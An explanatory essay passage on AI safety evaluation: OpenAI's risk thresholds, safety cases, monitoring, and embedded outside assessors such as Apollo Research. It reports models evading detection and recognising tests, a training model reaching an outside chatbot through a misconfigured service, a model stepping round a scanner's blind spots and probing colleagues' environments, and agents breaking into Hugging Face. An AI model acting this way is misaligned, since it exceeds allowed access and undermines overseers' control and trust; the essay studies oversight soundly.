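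Loss of control is harder to test. One mark of OpenAI's second tier is that a model can reliably evade detection by various evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A model that passes a test for misbehaviour may lack this ability or may be using it. Evaluators can instruct a model to evade detection, as AISI did in its sandbox experiment, but they then depend on the model to make a real effort. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. For harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before release.

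### What counts as an acceptable risk

OpenAI's framework requires it to document why a model's remaining risks are acceptable. These risks include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The company considers both the probability and the scale of harm, so its claim is closer to an average-case claim than to a promise that nothing will go wrong. However, the standard contains no equivalent of ε, the permitted error, or δ, the chance of exceeding it. OpenAI describes its decision about whether a model has reached a threshold as a "holistic judgment".

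OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, similarly forbids releasing a model with a "High" capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. If reasonable people disagreed about what is sufficient, no test result could show who was right.

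The most useful requirement is that the justification include reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold. For example, a company might judge a model acceptable as long as nobody connects it to laboratory equipment. An outsider could check whether anyone has, but only if the company publishes the condition, which a duty to document it doesn't guarantee.

### How a safety case combines tests with other evidence

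A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable in a particular setting. Engineers use them in aviation and nuclear power. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in older industries.

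Safety cases for AI can combine several arguments, and each uses tests differently.

| Argument | What tests can contribute | What has to be true as well |
|---|---|---|
| The model couldn't cause serious harm if it tried | Low scores on dangerous tasks | The model did its best, and nobody will find a much better way to use it |
| The model wouldn't try | Good behaviour in tempting situations | The model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test |
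| Safeguards would stop it | Failed attempts to break out of a sandbox or get past a filter | Real attempts are no stronger than the ones in the tests |
| People would notice in time | Alarms in planted or replayed cases | Real misbehaviour looks enough like those cases |

The arguments can compensate for one another's weaknesses. For instance, if tests can't show that a model wouldn't misbehave, a strong sandbox may make that matter less.

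OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers all these arguments except inability. While OpenAI trains a model, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm, according to a Japanese news report on the document (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Once employees use the model in their daily work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on filters, and more still after public release.

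The argument therefore relies more on the model's good behaviour just as the model gains more users and tools. If a model can recognise when it is being tested, good behaviour is the part of the argument that tests support least well. By then OpenAI has more evidence about the model, including how it behaved when employees used it, but those employees have little reason to attack the model.

Real incidents have also tested these layers. On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That doesn't include the time people need to notice a problem and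 decide to give the order, which caused most of the delay in September. To shorten that time, OpenAI now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

### A test result as a premise

The following invented example shows how a developer could use test results in a safety case without claiming too much. The developer wants its staff to use a coding agent for 100,000 tasks next month and is worried that the agent will send confidential data outside the company. It has two test results:

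- The agent repeated 30,000 of last month's tasks in a simulation and leaked nothing. By the rule of three, it leaks data in fewer than one task in 10,000. This assumes that next month's tasks resemble last month's, that the agent doesn't behave differently in the simulation, and that the judge recognises every leak.
- The developer planted 300 leaks in the records, and the monitor caught them all. It therefore misses fewer than 1% of leaks, provided that real leaks resemble the planted ones.

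If all these conditions hold, the agent will leak data in fewer than ten of next month's 100,000 tasks on average, and the monitor will miss fewer than 1% of those leaks. The expected number of unnoticed leaks is therefore below 100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100, or 0.1. The developer has 95% confidence in each result, so it can have at least 90% confidence in the conclusion.

Writing down the conditions shows what would happen if one failed. If real leaks look nothing like the planted ones, the monitor might miss all of them, and the limit on unnoticed leaks rises from 0.1 to ten. If the agent behaves well only in simulations, the first result is worthless, but the monitor still has at least a 99% chance of catching the first real leak. The developer could then stop the agent before it did much more damage.

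That reassurance disappears if the agent finds a kind of leak the monitor can't detect, because it could then use it every time. OpenAI encountered something similar when a model working on long tasks openly took a series of steps to get round a scanner, each of which could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI warned that such a model can learn an approval system's blind spots. After this and similar incidents, it stopped its staff from using the model and rebuilt the monitoring to check whole sequences of actions.

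OpenAI tested the new system by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model had tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments. It failed, but some readers might not call the attempt minor. The test also covers only kinds of misbehaviour somebody had already noticed, so it can't show how many others remain.

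### What outside auditors will check

Until recently, developers mostly checked their own claims. In September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor that assesses whether the controls are working, and a board committee that oversees all three (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

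Checking whether a company followed its safety procedures is a narrower task than certifying its model. An auditor could truthfully report that the company ran every test it had promised, kept its monitors on and dealt with each alarm. The model might still have a fault that the tests and monitors couldn't detect.

The companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired before the company has settled its minimum standards may also have little to measure the controls against at first.

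OpenAI has made arrangements with four organisations, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will investigate whether models work against their developers, and the evaluation organisation METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The research group Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The interpretability company Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

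These assessors can see much more than an evaluator who only sends prompts. They may get source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model from different stages of training, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why outsiders need this access: models can do harm inside a company before release, many risks depend on the company's procedures, and a finished model may recognise its tests. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in development.

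Six people from Apollo will spend four months assessing four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control mechanisms. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the claims in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Claim | What it covers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | The rewards and data that shaped the model | Assessors recognising rewards that encourage it indirectly |
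| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | Only what happened in the tests | Nothing more, unless someone extends it to real use |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | A finite record of past activity | Someone or something having recognised every attempt |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Every attempt, including future ones | Models continuing to reveal their plans |

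A month earlier, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had listed the claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence. One was that strong tests suggest the model has no propensity for subversion, which is a claim about a hidden property. The pilot's version covers only what the tests elicited, so it is easier to support with evidence. The earlier list also required that subversive reasoning "would be detected", whereas the pilot's version concerns whether it would be detectable, which can be true even if nobody is looking for it.

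The claim about internal use concerns the past, so assessors could in principle settle it by checking every record, without guessing about untested inputs. But they can recognise a disguised attempt only if something in the record reveals it. If models can hide their plans, finding no attempts is much weaker evidence that none occurred.

Restrictions on what assessors can publish also limit what readers can learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee and can't establish it independently, it can publish the information only if OpenAI formally attests to it, so Apollo is then relying on OpenAI's word. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

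Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the agreement. Apollo may need to use that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that restricted access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it provides less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

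### Are conditional claims strong enough to act on?

A board or regulator deciding whether a model can be released may find a claim with five conditions of little use. If nobody can tell whether the model recognises its tests, a certificate that assumes it does not recognise them doesn't seem to help with the decision. Developers could also list so many conditions that they could never be blamed for a mistake.

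People in other fields often make serious decisions on conditional evidence. If 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none has a particular fatal reaction, the true rate could still be nearly one in 1,000. Regulators may approve the drug anyway if its benefits are large enough, then collect reports from doctors and withdraw it if the reaction turns out to be too common. Aviation authorities approve aircraft on assumptions about maintenance and about what pilots will do in an emergency.

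Those assumptions can be wrong. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction in the 737 MAX's automatic flight controls, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Aviation authorities then grounded the aircraft worldwide. The case supports both sides, because the assumption failed, but regulators had a procedure for withdrawing the approval once it had.

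A conditional claim is therefore most useful when someone has decided in advance what will happen if a condition fails. OpenAI, for example, treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule this out, and automatically stops a job when the model reaches the internet. As a result, some models will get stricter safeguards than they need, and some harmless jobs will stop.

The comparison with medicine and aviation is weaker in other ways. A drug can't recognise a clinical trial and behave differently in it, and its formula doesn't change every few months. Monitoring after deployment also comes too late to prevent a failure that could kill many people at once.

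Authorities can also ground an aircraft without its manufacturer's consent. The Accord provides no comparable power because it creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. OpenAI says it wants mandatory national rules, and it supports two California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.
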